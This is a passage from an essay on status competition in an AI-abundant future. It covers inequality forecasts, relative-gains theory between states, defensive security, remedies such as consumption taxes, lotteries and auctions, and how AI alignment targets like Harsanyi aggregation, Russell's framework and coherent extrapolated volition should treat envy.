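How hard people compete depends on how much better off the winners end up. In the United States, the people who win top jobs are increasingly also owners of capital. Milanović (2026) calls this *homoploutia*, from the Greek for "same" and "wealth", in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, an essay written with the historian Nils Gilman. The term refers to people who are in the top tenth for income from work, income from capital and total income. About 3 percent of Americans are in this group, and the share has risen along with inequality since the early 1980s. In Mexico the share is below 1 percent, because the rich there mostly don't work for a salary and successful doctors and lawyers own too little capital.

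The Italian version, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026), puts this class's capital income at about $20,500 per person a year, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. About 60 percent of American households have almost no capital income. Families with both salaries and capital income can live on their investments if they lose a job, and on their salaries if the stock market falls. A place at an elite university could lead to a top salary and, through savings, into the class that owns capital.

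Milanović and Gilman expect AI to end this arrangement of the past forty years in one way or another. If machines do the work of well-paid professionals, people without capital lose their main way of acquiring it. According to Milanovic's *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (2026), the essay draws on his earlier piece *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, which imagines a rich society with four classes. At the bottom, people whom AI has made unemployable live on benefits for life. Above them are service workers with modest wages, whose jobs AI may take next. Then come people with both high pay and capital, whose number may even grow because they can afford shares in the most profitable firms. At the top are perhaps thousands of extraordinarily rich people.

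Milanovic offers this as a sketch and says nobody can predict the effects of such a general technology. But if it came true, losing the contest for a good job would leave people far worse off than it does now, and they would presumably fight harder to win. The rich would also compete with one another, and he imagines some of them leading the discontented against their rivals, as ambitious men did at the fall of the Roman republic.

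Some evidence also suggests that AI narrows the gaps between workers. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, describes research on more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average and by around 30 percent among the less experienced and less skilled. In a separate randomized experiment, AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. If this carries over to pay, a degree will be worth less and the race for credentials may slow.

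Leigh still expects owners of capital to gain the most, so this evidence doesn't contradict Milanović and Gilman. Workers' pay could become more equal while the gap between workers and owners grows. Students would then have less reason to compete with one another, but also less hope of becoming owners.

### When one state's gain is another's loss

Citizens who lose a contest usually have courts and police to protect them from the winner. States have no government above them, so they may worry about what a partner will do with its gains. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that this makes states turn down deals that would benefit them. He proposed that a state values a deal at

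own gain − *k* × (partner's gain − own gain),

where *k* measures how much the gap worries it. Suppose a trade agreement is worth 3 to A and 5 to B. A refuses if *k* is above 1.5, because the gap then outweighs its own gain. If a larger economy makes the same agreement worth 30 to A and 50 to B, the threshold is still 1.5. On Grieco's account, growth alone doesn't make a wary state any more willing to sign.

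Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this problem is severe only when there are two states, or a few very unequal ones. Suppose A gains 3 from the deal, B gains 5, and A cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all the other states. If B is the only other state, A ends up 2 behind. If there is also a third state that gains nothing, the others' average is 2.5 and A ends up 0.5 ahead. With ten states, eight of which gain nothing, A is about 2.4 ahead. A would give up that lead by refusing the deal. The argument is less reassuring when two countries are far ahead of the rest, as the United States and China are in advanced AI.

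Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, questioned whether states care about relative gains in themselves. In his model, they want only to be well off, but one of them may use what it gains from a deal to attack the other. If conquering B is worth 100 to A and a war would cost A 60, A attacks when its chance of winning is above 60 percent. B should refuse a trade deal that would raise that chance from 50 to 70 percent, however profitable the deal is. If war would cost A 90, B can safely sign the same deal.

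The answer therefore depends on how much a side loses by fighting compared with what it gains by winning. Abundance could raise or lower this ratio. If the losses and the prize both grow tenfold, the ratio stays the same. If robots do the fighting and A loses only machines that it can cheaply replace, its losses shrink relative to the prize, and deals that used to be safe become dangerous.

### Could defense make unequal states safe?

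Drexler hopes for purely defensive security systems, which would matter most between unequal powers, though *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* doesn't explain how such systems would work. If they can be built, Powell's work suggests that states could stop worrying about relative gains.

Suppose the economy has grown a thousandfold, and one country, A, has 90 percent of it while its rival, B, has the rest. If both spend the same fraction on arms, A outspends B nine to one. B is safe only if each dollar it spends on defense can offset nine dollars of attack. Further growth doesn't help B, because the ratio stays the same.

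Growth does help if B needs only a fixed amount of defense, however much A spends. A shield that costs $50 billion a year takes 5 percent of a $1 trillion economy, but only 0.5 percent once the economy has grown tenfold. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found some support for this possibility in 2019. They concluded that when both sides keep investing more, the extra investment often favors attackers at first but eventually favors defenders. A small army leaves gaps in its front line, but a large enough one can cover all of it, and extra invaders then achieve less. Similarly, a defender who searches software thoroughly enough may find nearly every flaw before an attacker does. These defenses work because a border has a limited length and a program has a limited number of flaws. There may be no such limit for a weapon that an attacker could keep redesigning, such as an engineered virus.

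Nuclear weapons already give some weaker states this kind of security. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that France had about 290 warheads in January 2025, while Russia had more than 4,000 in its military stockpile. France doesn't need to match Russia's arsenal, because even a small part of its own could destroy Russia's largest cities. But France protects itself by threatening retaliation, whereas Drexler wants systems that can defend but not attack.

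A defense that cannot help an attacker is hard to build. A country with many missiles and a reliable missile defense could strike first and block the retaliation. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states can still all be safe if defense has the advantage and they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress meets the second condition because it can't move, but a missile defense may not, since whether it threatens anyone depends on what other weapons its owner has.

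Unequal growth is dangerous even before one side pulls far ahead. If A and B start with economies of equal size, and A's grows by 15 percent a year while B's grows by 3 percent, A's will be three times as large within ten years. B might prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. A could promise not to exploit its future strength, but, as James Fearon argued in 1995, B has little reason to believe a promise nobody can enforce. Good defenses would solve this only if B had them before A pulled ahead.

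Drexler's claim is therefore possible but far from established. It holds only if defenses stop getting more expensive as the attacker gets richer, do not make it safer for their owner to attack, and arrive early enough. Even then, they would protect only what each state already has. Drexler grants that the desire for power over others remains a problem, and safety would not satisfy a government that wants to be the leading power.

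## Can rivalry over status be made less costly?

No policy can put everyone in the top tenth of a ranking. But people might mind less about being outside it, or give up less trying to get in. Some writers expect this to happen without any policy, because a rich society gives people more things to be good at.

### More ladders to climb

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Equality, Envy, Exploitation, Etc*, traced envy to the way people judge themselves. He imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 basketball jump shots out of 150, while everyone else there sinks one. The man thinks he is very good until Jerry West, one of the best professionals of the time, comes along. The man still shoots as accurately as before, but people have no standard for shooting well apart from how others shoot. Nozick therefore doubted that making everyone more capable would make them think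 better of themselves. Leon Trotsky had predicted that under communism the average person would reach the level of Aristotle or Goethe. Nozick replied that people in such a society would take no more pride in this than people now take in having hands that can grasp things.

People can partly escape this problem by valuing different things. Suppose a musician scores 8 out of 10 for music and 4 for wealth, and a banker scores 4 for music and 8 for wealth. If both give equal weight to music and wealth, they tie at 6. If each gives three-quarters of the weight to their own strength, each scores 7 by their own standard and the other scores 5, so each ranks higher in their own eyes.

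Nozick thought the most promising society would have no common weighting of the traits people compare, so that more people could find something they did well and some others valued. He doubted that a government could bring this about by, say, playing down the importance of wealth, because people would compare looks or intelligence instead, or, if the campaign was popular, how much they had contributed to it. He also worried that removing differences one by one would leave people with fewer chances to excel, which could make envy worse.

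*Envy*, a chapter of Anthony de Jasay's *The State*, dismisses that last worry. De Jasay argues that even Mao's young cultural revolutionaries hardly reduced the number of inequalities a person could notice. But this also weakens Nozick's hope, because someone inclined to compare can always find a measure on which they rank low, however many others they could do well on.

The libertarian writer Will Wilkinson was more optimistic, arguing in 2006 that each status contest has only one winner but the number of contests is unlimited, since every hobby, church and musical genre adds another. In *Class, Flatus, Parties* (2006), the political scientist Henry Farrell replied that people also rank the contests. A world-class Scrabble player gets far fewer party invitations than a world-class soccer player. An office worker whom colleagues despise may be a champion in an online game at night, but he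 knows that most people think little of online games.

Wilkinson answered that few people agree on how to rank the ladders, and that most don't need to. The quarterback of a winning high-school team in a football-crazy Texas town feels on top of the world, even though professionals are better and more famous. Farrell conceded in the comments that people dispute the ranking, but he still thought the ladders were connected closely enough to cause trouble. They disagree partly about what status means. Wilkinson is talking about how people feel among those they know, and Farrell about how a stranger would treat them.

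Chris Bertram, commenting on Farrell's post, pointed out that many of Hirsch's examples, such as houses in beautiful places, need not involve status. Having more hobbies would not give the ten households a second seafront plot.

### Is status zero-sum?

The musician and the banker can both feel ahead, which seems to contradict the common view that status is zero-sum. The essay *The Economics of Social Status* accepts that view "to a first approximation", because people have only so much influence to give one another, but adds that the same person can have low status at work and high status at church.

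The philosopher Yvette Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, objects to the term "zero-sum" because it requires gains and losses to cancel exactly. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to lead their party, but it is Ana's lifelong dream and Ben would just quite like it. Ana gains more by winning than Ben loses. Drissen therefore prefers to call such contests "win-lose", meaning that one side can do better only if the other does worse. Gains and losses cancel exactly only if we treat status as a fixed total, separate from the jobs and houses that bring it, and nobody has status in that form.

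In any one ranking, nobody can move up without somebody else moving down. But the total satisfaction people get from their rank can rise if the top places go to those who care most about them, or if people compete in different rankings.

### Would markets supply the ladders?

The economist Vlad Tarko thinks markets tend to make rivalry over status less harmful. His paper *Polycentric status contests* (2026) starts from Hirsch's fear that status contests will overrun rich societies. It sorts positional goods by how harmful the competition for them is, and models how suppliers respond when the prices of these goods change. Tarko concludes that markets tend to break up the worst hierarchies into competing ones and turn damaging contests for status into more beneficial contests for prestige. He thinks governments often prop up a single dominant hierarchy instead.

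Tullock's contest model illustrates how this could work. When ten equal rivals compete for a $100,000 prize, each can expect to gain only $1,000 after costs. Suppose anyone can leave and take the top place on a smaller ladder, worth $4,000. People will leave until only five remain, because each of those five can also expect to gain $4,000.

| Value of the top place on a smaller ladder | Rivals left on the main ladder | Their total spending | Expected gain for each of the ten |
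|---|---|---|---|
| No smaller ladders | 10 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| $4,000 | 5 | $80,000 | $4,000 |
| $25,000 | 2 | $50,000 | $25,000 |

So smaller ladders could help a great deal even if Farrell is right that people look down on them. In the second row, the top of a smaller ladder is worth only a twenty-fifth of the main prize, but everyone can expect four times as much as before. Waste falls less, because the five who still compete for the main prize spend $80,000 between them.

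The example overstates the benefits of small ladders, because each person who leaves gets one without rivals. A ladder with only one person on it brings little esteem. One of Farrell's commenters, who played the board game Go, said that it had about 10,000 active players in the United States and that players complained there were too few of them.

Tarko faces a similar limit in *The Future of Meaningful Work* (2026), where he repeats a well-known estimate that a maker of niche products can live on 1,000 "true fans" who each pay $100 a year. The internet makes such fans easier to find. But if the average person is a true fan of ten makers, only one person in a hundred can have 1,000 fans. For everyone to have that many, the average person would have to follow 1,000 makers. Someone who spent eight hours a day on this would have about three hours a year for each maker.

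Tarko also acknowledges that markets create envy. Some of the many people who succeed modestly will always feel they deserve the spectacular success that only a few achieve. He suspects, for example, that thousands of mediocre guitarists think the rock star Slash is overrated.

Old hierarchies can also last a long time. *Why the Best Firms Charge Less*, a blog post on the sociologist Joel Podolny, notes that the leading investment banks have kept their places for decades despite intense competition. Skeptic's *It’s About Respect, Stupid* quotes the journalist David Goodhart, who sees education as "a single route into a single dominant cognitive class" that has taken status away from skilled manual work. If he is right, rich societies can lose ways to earn status as well as gain them.

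Competition over wealth may be the hardest form of status rivalry to avoid, because money can buy success in so many others. A rich person can fund a museum, hire a tennis coach or run for office. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1983 that inequality does less harm when winners in one part of life can't convert their success into advantages in the rest. Material abundance might make coaching cheap enough for everyone, which would reduce the advantage wealth gives in tennis, but museums would still have a limited number of walls to name after donors.

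Wilkinson claimed that people often arrange their lives to rank well, but he cited no studies. The evidence is mixed. Nicolas Bottan and Ricardo Perez-Truglia surveyed 1,080 American medical students who were choosing where to train, and found that some cared how their income would compare with other people's in the area. But when families choose schools, rank often doesn't seem to be the main consideration. In a 2003 analysis of more than 100,000 fifteen-year-olds in 26 countries, Herbert Marsh and Kit-Tai Hau found that equally able students thought less of their own abilities when their schoolmates were stronger. Parents still compete for places at selective schools, presumably because these schools offer other advantages. If abundance made those advantages less important, more families might choose a school where their child would feel clever.

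### Taxing the competition

Robert Frank, who popularized the idea of comparative goods, would rather make the existing contests cheaper. He told the Resolve Riffs Investment Podcast that middle-income Americans build bigger houses even though their hourly wages have barely risen after inflation. They do so because the people around them are building bigger houses, a trend that started with the people at the top.

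Frank's remedy is a progressive consumption tax. Households would report their income and savings and pay tax on the difference, minus a large exemption, at rates that rise with spending. With an exemption of $30,000, a family that earns $130,000 and saves $20,000 would owe tax on $80,000. At a top rate of 100 percent, someone who adds a $2 million wing to a mansion would owe another $2 million in tax. Frank thinks the owner would lose little by building a smaller wing, because other rich people would also build smaller ones. If such a tax applied to the auction for the seafront plot, the same household would win and pay the same total, but the winning bid would fall from about $240,000 to $120,000 and the other $120,000 would go to the public.

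The right rate depends on how much harm one person's spending does to others. In the earlier formula for wellbeing, others' losses cancel a fraction *b* of the benefit a person gets from consuming more. A worker who earns *w* an hour and pays tax at rate *t* will keep working until an hour of leisure is worth (1 − *t*)*w*. But an hour's work adds only (1 − *b*)*w* to the benefit of everyone together. The worker therefore stops at the right point if

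(1 − *t*)*w* = (1 − *b*)*w*, so *t* = *b*.

If *b* is 0.3 and the worker earns $50 an hour, others lose the equivalent of $15 for each hour worked. Without a tax, the worker will give up an hour of leisure worth up to $50 for a combined benefit of only $35. A 30 percent tax reduces take-home pay to $35, so the worker stops when an hour of leisure is worth more than that. The government has to return the money or spend it on something people value as much.

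The result applies to people with equal incomes, but the same formula supports higher rates on the rich. Someone with three times the average income gets a third as much wellbeing from an extra dollar as someone with the average income, but that dollar raises average income just as much. When *b* is 0.3, other people together lose 90 percent as much wellbeing as the rich person gains. If the rich person's income is more than about 3.3 times the average, other people lose more wellbeing than the rich person gains.

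The first difficulty with the tax is that estimates of *b* run from about 0 to about 1, so the correcting rate could be almost anything. *b* also differs between goods, but a broad tax falls on a beach holiday, which people compare relatively little, as well as on a sports car. Many countries already tax additional earnings at 30 percent or more for other reasons, so some of the correction may already be in place.

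People can also shift their rivalry to whatever the law doesn't cover. In a story by the 14th-century Florentine writer Franco Sacchetti, an official trying to enforce a ban on showy clothes confronts a woman about her buttons. She tells him they are studs, because they have no buttonholes. Frank's tax would be harder to dodge because it covers nearly all spending, but it deliberately exempts savings. Trammell's competitive investors, each trying to amass the larger fortune, would owe little until they spent the money. Their investments might fund useful factories, but could also give them more power over everyone else.

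A tax on spending also doesn't apply to contests in which people mainly use up time. The ten candidates who each study for another year to win three jobs would pay no tax on those hours. If machines did most paid work, more rivalry might take this form, and there would be less overwork for a tax to discourage.

Some rivalry also benefits people outside it. *Some Status Games Are Worth Playing* describes the economist Roger Congleton's distinction between contests that merely waste effort and those that produce something for people who aren't competing. Scientists may race to publish a cure for the sake of status, but patients still benefit. Van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram (2020), in *Competition for Status Creates Superstars*, found in a laboratory game that competition for status can lead one player to provide a good that benefits the whole group. A model in *The Importance of Social Status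 in a Rent-Seeking Society* (2024) suggests that when people care more about status, they may put more effort into creating wealth or into taking it from others, depending partly on how secure property rights are. A tax on all consumption would apply to people's spending whether they created their wealth or took it from others.

Experience with taxes and restrictions is not very encouraging. In 1991, the United States introduced a 10 percent tax on the part of a price above a threshold, such as $100,000 for boats and $10,000 for furs and jewelry. Yacht sales slumped, and Congress's Joint Economic Committee estimated that the tax had eliminated 7,600 jobs in boatbuilding. Congress repealed most of it in 1993. A recession had begun before the tax took effect, so the tax can't explain the whole slump. It also covered only new goods, so buyers could switch to used yachts. A fall in yacht sales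 doesn't show that rivalry among the rich had eased.

South Korea tried to limit competition in education by making private cram schools close earlier, at 10 p.m. in some places. Hoon Choi and Álvaro Choi found in 2016 that the curfew had not significantly reduced the hours or money that families spent on private tutoring. The curfew did not reduce the reward for winning a university place.

### Lotteries, tiers and auctions

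Organizers can instead change how people get the prize. Xiao (2026), in *Allocating Positional Goods*, studies how to do this when people care about rank. In the model, a person's status is the share of people below them plus half the share at their own level. If a school gives everyone the same grade, each student's status is one half. If it divides the class evenly into two grades, students with the higher grade have a status of three-quarters and the rest have one-quarter. Average status is one half either way, but people differ in how much they would give up for a higher place.

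Suppose the amounts people would pay to move from the bottom of a ranking to the top are spread evenly from nothing to $12,000. In an open contest, those who care most spend most and finish highest. The table compares what they are left with after spending with what they would have under a lottery and under an auction whose proceeds everyone shares equally.

| What a person would pay to go from bottom to top | Contest that uses up the spending | Lottery, or the same level for all | Auction with shared proceeds |
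|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| $6,000 | $1,500 | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| $12,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| Average | $2,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |

Nobody in this example is better off in the contest than in the lottery. Even the keenest person, who is sure to finish first, has to spend so much to win that they would do just as well with a lottery ticket. The auction is best for everyone, because the top places go to those who want them most and no money is wasted. But it works only if people bid something that others can use, such as money, which the organizer can share out. An organizer cannot give students back the hours they spent preparing for an exam, so for contests of that kind the lottery is the better choice in this example.

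In these numbers, willingness to pay measures how much someone cares. In practice it also depends on wealth, so an auction may give the top places to rich people who care little about them.

The ranking of contest and lottery can reverse in Xiao's model of education, where more able students find effort easier. If a few students are far more able than the rest, they may gain so much from standing out that the contest is better for students on average, although less able students still lose. Xiao suggests that this may be why graduate schools select by merit while lower levels of education more often use lotteries. The less able students might reasonably object that they don't benefit when a few superstars raise the average.

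Sellers usually have the opposite incentive from a school that wants to spare its students. Xiao finds that, under fairly standard conditions, a seller makes the most money by offering as many levels as possible. This may be why airlines have so many boarding groups. In this kind of model, a seller of an ordinary good that costs nothing to make does best with one version at one price, but extra tiers of a positional good raise revenue even when they cost nothing to make, because buyers are paying for rank. Abundance would give sellers no reason to stop creating them. Under a rule that allowed only one tier, a seller could still earn at least half the maximum revenue. The rule would also leave buyers better off overall if the seller would serve everyone anyway and no small group valued status far more than the rest.

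Beijing and Shanghai both limited the number of new car licenses, but Beijing gave them out by lottery and Shanghai sold them at auction. Shanjun Li estimated in 2018 that Beijing's lottery reduced welfare by nearly $6 billion in a single year compared with an auction, because many licenses went to people who didn't value them highly. This agrees with the last two columns of the table, though most people presumably want a license to drive rather than to outrank their neighbors.

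A lottery has one advantage that these figures omit. Nozick thought that some inequalities hurt because people believe the winners *deserved* to win, but someone who loses a university place in a draw has no reason to feel less able than the person who got it. The winner also has less to boast about, so a degree from that university might confer less status and attract fewer people who want it for prestige.

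### Agreeing to stop

Rivals could also agree to compete less. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that many hockey players chose not to wear helmets, because a helmet put them at a slight disadvantage, even though they might have voted for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Such a rule protects all the players without changing who wins.

Without enforcement, these agreements are fragile. If two rivals for a $100,000 prize in Tullock's model agree to cut their spending from $25,000 to $5,000 each, each one's expected gain rises from $25,000 to $45,000. But if one keeps the agreement, the other does best by secretly spending about $17,400, for an expected gain of about $60,300. An agreement to spend nothing is even riskier, because a rival who breaks it by spending a single dollar wins the whole prize. The unbreakable contracts that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect from advanced AI would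 help only if somebody could observe what each rival puts in, and some efforts, such as practicing the violin at home, are hard to observe.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "solved world" in which human labor is obsolete and human nature is "fully malleable". People in such a world could weaken or remove their desire for rank, so they might not need to restrain it.

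However, this would still require agreement. Parents who gave up the desire on a child's behalf might leave the child worse off among ambitious classmates, as long as rank still brought other benefits. If 99 people out of 100 gave up wanting to lead, the last one would take charge with almost no opposition. That would be dangerous in a government, though it might not matter in a chess club.

People at the top would also be poor judges of whether others should change, because they have the most to gain if everyone else becomes content with a lower place. Some people would see their ambition as part of who they are. A runner who no longer cared about winning might be happier, but she might also train less and never find out how fast she could run.

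Nozick thought people could care about some things without comparing themselves with others. He found it bizarre to want to be the most enlightened person alive rather than as enlightened as possible, and suggested that the most important things may not be comparable at all. But he doubted that this would make much difference to society, since so much of what people value does involve comparison.

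A smaller change would be to make losing hurt less while still letting people enjoy competing. Most chess players manage something like this when they lose to a friend. Learning their colleagues' pay upset the lower-paid California university staff but did not please the higher-paid ones. If other rankings work the same way, easing the losers' disappointment would take little pleasure away from the winners. The experiments by Imas and Madarász suggest that some winners would object, because they were paying partly for other people's disappointment at going without.

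## What should an AI system do with people's wishes to outrank one another?

If A and B each want to be the richer of the two, an AI system meant to serve them both can't satisfy both wishes. An alignment target that consists of everyone's preferences therefore has to specify how much such wishes count.

Such wishes also make it harder to find changes that everyone welcomes. A gift to B that costs A nothing is normally a Pareto improvement, but not if A minds B's gain even slightly. Suppose that A and B each mind a unit of the other's gain half as much as they enjoy a unit of their own. Both will accept a change only if neither gains more than twice as much as the other. If they mind the other's gain as much as they enjoy their own, only equal gains avoid an objection, and those leave neither feeling better off. If they mind it one and a half times as much, each will feel 5 units better off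 when both lose 10. Drexler's hope for changes that benefit everyone therefore depends on people not minding one another's gains too much.

### Adding up wishes

An obvious way to serve two people is to maximize their total satisfaction. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach in AI research to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that the system and all the people it serves make consistent choices under risk and share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Under these assumptions, the system must maximize a weighted sum of people's satisfaction.

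Let *a* and *b* stand for what A and B have. If A's satisfaction is *a* − *kb* and B's is just *b*, the total is

*a* + (1 − *k*)*b*.

Here *k* measures how much A minds what B has. A unit for A adds 1 to the total, and a unit for B adds only 1 − *k*, so even slight envy leads the system to give A everything there is to share. If *k* is 1.5, each unit B holds lowers the total by 0.5, so the system does best by taking B's units away, even if nobody else can use them.

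The result is less extreme if satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what people have, as in the earlier formula for wellbeing. A's satisfaction is then ln *a* − *k* ln *b* and B's is ln *b*, so the system gives A a share of 1/(2 − *k*).

| How much A minds what B has (*k*) | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 or more | Practically everything | Practically nothing |

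A *k* of 1/3 is the level at which people in the Harvard survey would switch worlds, so these values are plausible. The shares don't depend on how much there is to divide. If the economy grows a thousandfold, B becomes much richer but still gets only 40 percent.

A designer might object that A has too much say here, because A's wishes about B count on top of A's wishes for A. Suppose the system instead gives each person one point to spread over everything they care about. With a *k* of 0.5, A puts two-thirds of a point on having more and one-third on B having less. B puts a full point on having more, which leaves two-thirds after subtracting A's third. The weights on *a* and *b* are now equal, so the system splits everything evenly, as it would at any other *k*.

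But this doesn't protect anyone from the combined dislike of many people. Suppose that ten people each mind an unpopular neighbor's gains a tenth as much as they enjoy their own. In the simple sum, their objections cancel out the value of his gains. With twenty such people, the system can raise the total by taking things from him. Under the one-point limit, ten people can still reduce the weight of his gains to a tenth of the weight of theirs. In a system that serves millions, even very mild dislike could add up.

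Counting envy also rewards people for claiming to feel it. If reporting a *k* of 0.5 gets A two-thirds of everything, B has good reason to report the same. Once both do, they are back to an even split. If both report a *k* of 2, the total is highest when neither of them has anything.

### Envy and pride in *Human Compatible*

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which they don't know at first and have to learn from people's behavior. In one example, a robot called Robbie serves Alice and Bob by maximizing the sum of their satisfaction. The book's notes give a formula for Alice's satisfaction:

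(1 + *E* + *P*) × Alice's wellbeing + (*C* − *E* − *P*) × Bob's wellbeing.

*C* is how much Alice cares about Bob, *E* is how much she envies him when he is ahead, and *P* is how proud she is when she is ahead. In this formula, envy and pride lower the weight Alice gives to Bob's wellbeing, exactly as malice would. Russell calls the formula somewhat oversimplified, since people usually envy visible things such as possessions and may not see how hard someone worked for them.

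The sum can seem unfair even without envy. If Bob cares about Alice and she doesn't care about him, Robbie will give her more, because her wellbeing satisfies them both. Russell replies that Bob would be at peace with this, and suggests imagining Alice as Bob's newborn daughter.

Russell is willing to let designers put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" against sadism and malice. He considers doing the same with envy and pride but sees two difficulties. One is that envy and pride can make affection hard to detect. Suppose that Alice's *C*, her degree of caring about Bob, is 0.5 and that her envy and pride add up to 0.2. She then gives Bob's wellbeing a weight of 0.3 and her own 1.2, a ratio of one to four. Another Alice, with a *C* of 0.25 and no envy or pride, would make the same choices between her wellbeing and his. Robbie couldn't use those choices to tell the two Alices apart, but if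 it ignored envy and pride, it should treat the first as caring twice as much about Bob.

The other difficulty is that envy and pride are so common that ignoring them could have large effects. Russell suggests that they may be essential to self-esteem, especially in positive forms such as self-respect and admiration for others. To show their strength, he repeats a story the economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house and a child in a flood but said he was happy because his neighbor had lost even more. The story is secondhand, and the farmer may have been joking bitterly. Russell also hopes that daily contact with altruistic machines might make people less envious, but his later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* still lists relative preferences and positional goods among the open problems.

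Russell attributes the pursuit of positional goods to envy and pride. But an AI system that ignored both motives would still have to choose among the ten households that want to swim before breakfast.

### What a filter for envy would also remove

Harsanyi proposed a stricter rule in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). He first replaces people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in the right state of mind. He thinks hostile wishes could survive this correction, so he separately excludes those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In his view, our moral duties to others rest on goodwill, and goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. An envious person's other wishes still count as much as anyone else's.

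This rule would protect the unpopular neighbor when a crowd enjoys his losses more than he minds them. A system that counted every wish would have no grounds to object to the crowd. Harsanyi cites the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart for the contrary view, that even a sadist's pleasure is bad only because of its effects.

Harsanyi's rule violates a premise of his own theorem, that the system should prefer whatever everybody prefers. Suppose two people each mind the other's gains one and a half times as much as they enjoy their own. If each receives 10 units, both feel 5 units worse off, but a system that ignores envy counts a gain of 20. Harsanyi could reasonably reply that neither has a good reason to object to the other's luck, but the system is then no longer serving their preferences as they stand.

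Will Carrington Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, argues that the other filter, which removes choices people make rashly or in great excitement, makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The worry about freedom also applies to filtering out envy, since somebody has to decide which wishes count as envious. Harsanyi admits in a note that he has no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate and leaves the problem for later.

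That gap matters because people object to others' gains for different reasons. Suppose a system could give B $10,000 at no direct cost to A, and A objects. A may simply hate to see B do well. Or the two may do the same job, and B may be getting the money as a bonus because the manager is B's relative. Or B may have repeatedly taken A to court and would spend the money on better lawyers. In each case A might pay $1,000 to stop the gift, so the same *k* could describe envy, a complaint about unfair treatment or fear of a stronger rival. A filter that removes every negative weight on *b* would delete all three objections. Harsanyi's list has a similar problem because it includes resentment, which people often feel about injustice.

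A better filter would sort objections by what could end them. If A is afraid, a reliable guarantee that B can't use the money against A should be enough, and Drexler's purely defensive security systems are meant to provide such guarantees. If A objects to favoritism, a fair procedure should be enough, even if B wins again. If A is merely envious, A will be content only if B has less. People may not be honest about their reasons, so the system might have to offer the guarantee or the fair procedure and see whether the objection disappears.

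The system could also count the danger to A without counting A's feelings about B. If B's new lawyers would probably cost A $3,000, a system that predicts consequences well should subtract that from *a*. This works only if the system has evidence of the lawsuits, and A's fear may be the best evidence it has.

Experiments can separate these motives to some extent. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite and envy from paying to punish someone who has broken a social norm, and describes money-burning games as a way to study whether people will accept a loss to make others worse off. Outside the laboratory, the motives often mix. The California university employees who became less satisfied after looking up their colleagues' pay may have felt envious, unfairly treated or both. Tyssedal argues in another paper that concern for relative position and a sense of fairness strengthened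 together as humans evolved, because people competed for good terms of cooperation. If so, it may be hard to remove one from a model of human wishes without damaging the other.

The case against envy is still serious. *The Value of Envy* cites work that links envy to sabotage, assassination and the Nazi persecution of the Jews, but disputes the conclusion that people could do without it. AI systems might also learn hostile wishes from people. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* proposes filtering out human feedback that could encourage spite, and not selecting systems for how well they do compared with others. It acknowledges that less spiteful systems might be easier to exploit, but suggests that this doesn't make reducing spite harmful overall.

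### Reflection, equal shares and power

In 2004 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system should act on people's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The system would act only where those wishes agreed. A's envy of B might fade if A understood B's life better. Even if it didn't, it should have little influence, because A's wish to be ahead conflicts with B's.

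A complaint about favoritism would probably survive reflection and find wide support, though a complaint that matters only to a small minority might not. A's fear of a rival, B, is harder to handle. If reflection would make B wise and kind, A would have nothing to fear from that version of B, but the real B can still hire lawyers. The system would therefore have to work out what wiser people would want for people as they are now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how to put such an abstract ideal into practice.

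In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested a way for people to share resources without judging one another's wishes. He imagined shipwrecked people auctioning everything on an island, each with the same number of clamshells to bid. They repeat the auction until nobody would rather have someone else's bundle of goods. Dworkin called this condition the envy test, but it covers only wanting what another person has, not being bothered that they have it. An AI system could run such auctions among far more people, or give everyone equal resources and help them trade.

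In the example with A and B, equal shares would make A's envy powerless, because B cares only about *b* and will refuse any trade that lowers it. If there are several goods, A may be able to pay B to live in a less impressive house, but B then gains from the trade. Equal shares help less with the other two objections, because they don't stop a manager from favoring a relative or B from spending the whole share on lawyers.

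*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI agent that serves several people by increasing their power, meaning their ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want. If one person, A, envied another, B, A would get nothing extra for it, because the measure of power covers possible wishes and not just the ones A has. A's fear of B would count, since A can achieve less if B is able to ruin A. Unfair treatment would count if it left A with fewer options, but probably not if it was only insulting. Rank is still a problem because the agent can't give two people the power to finish ahead of each other, so at best it could give them equal chances of finishing ahead.

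### Assistants that take sides

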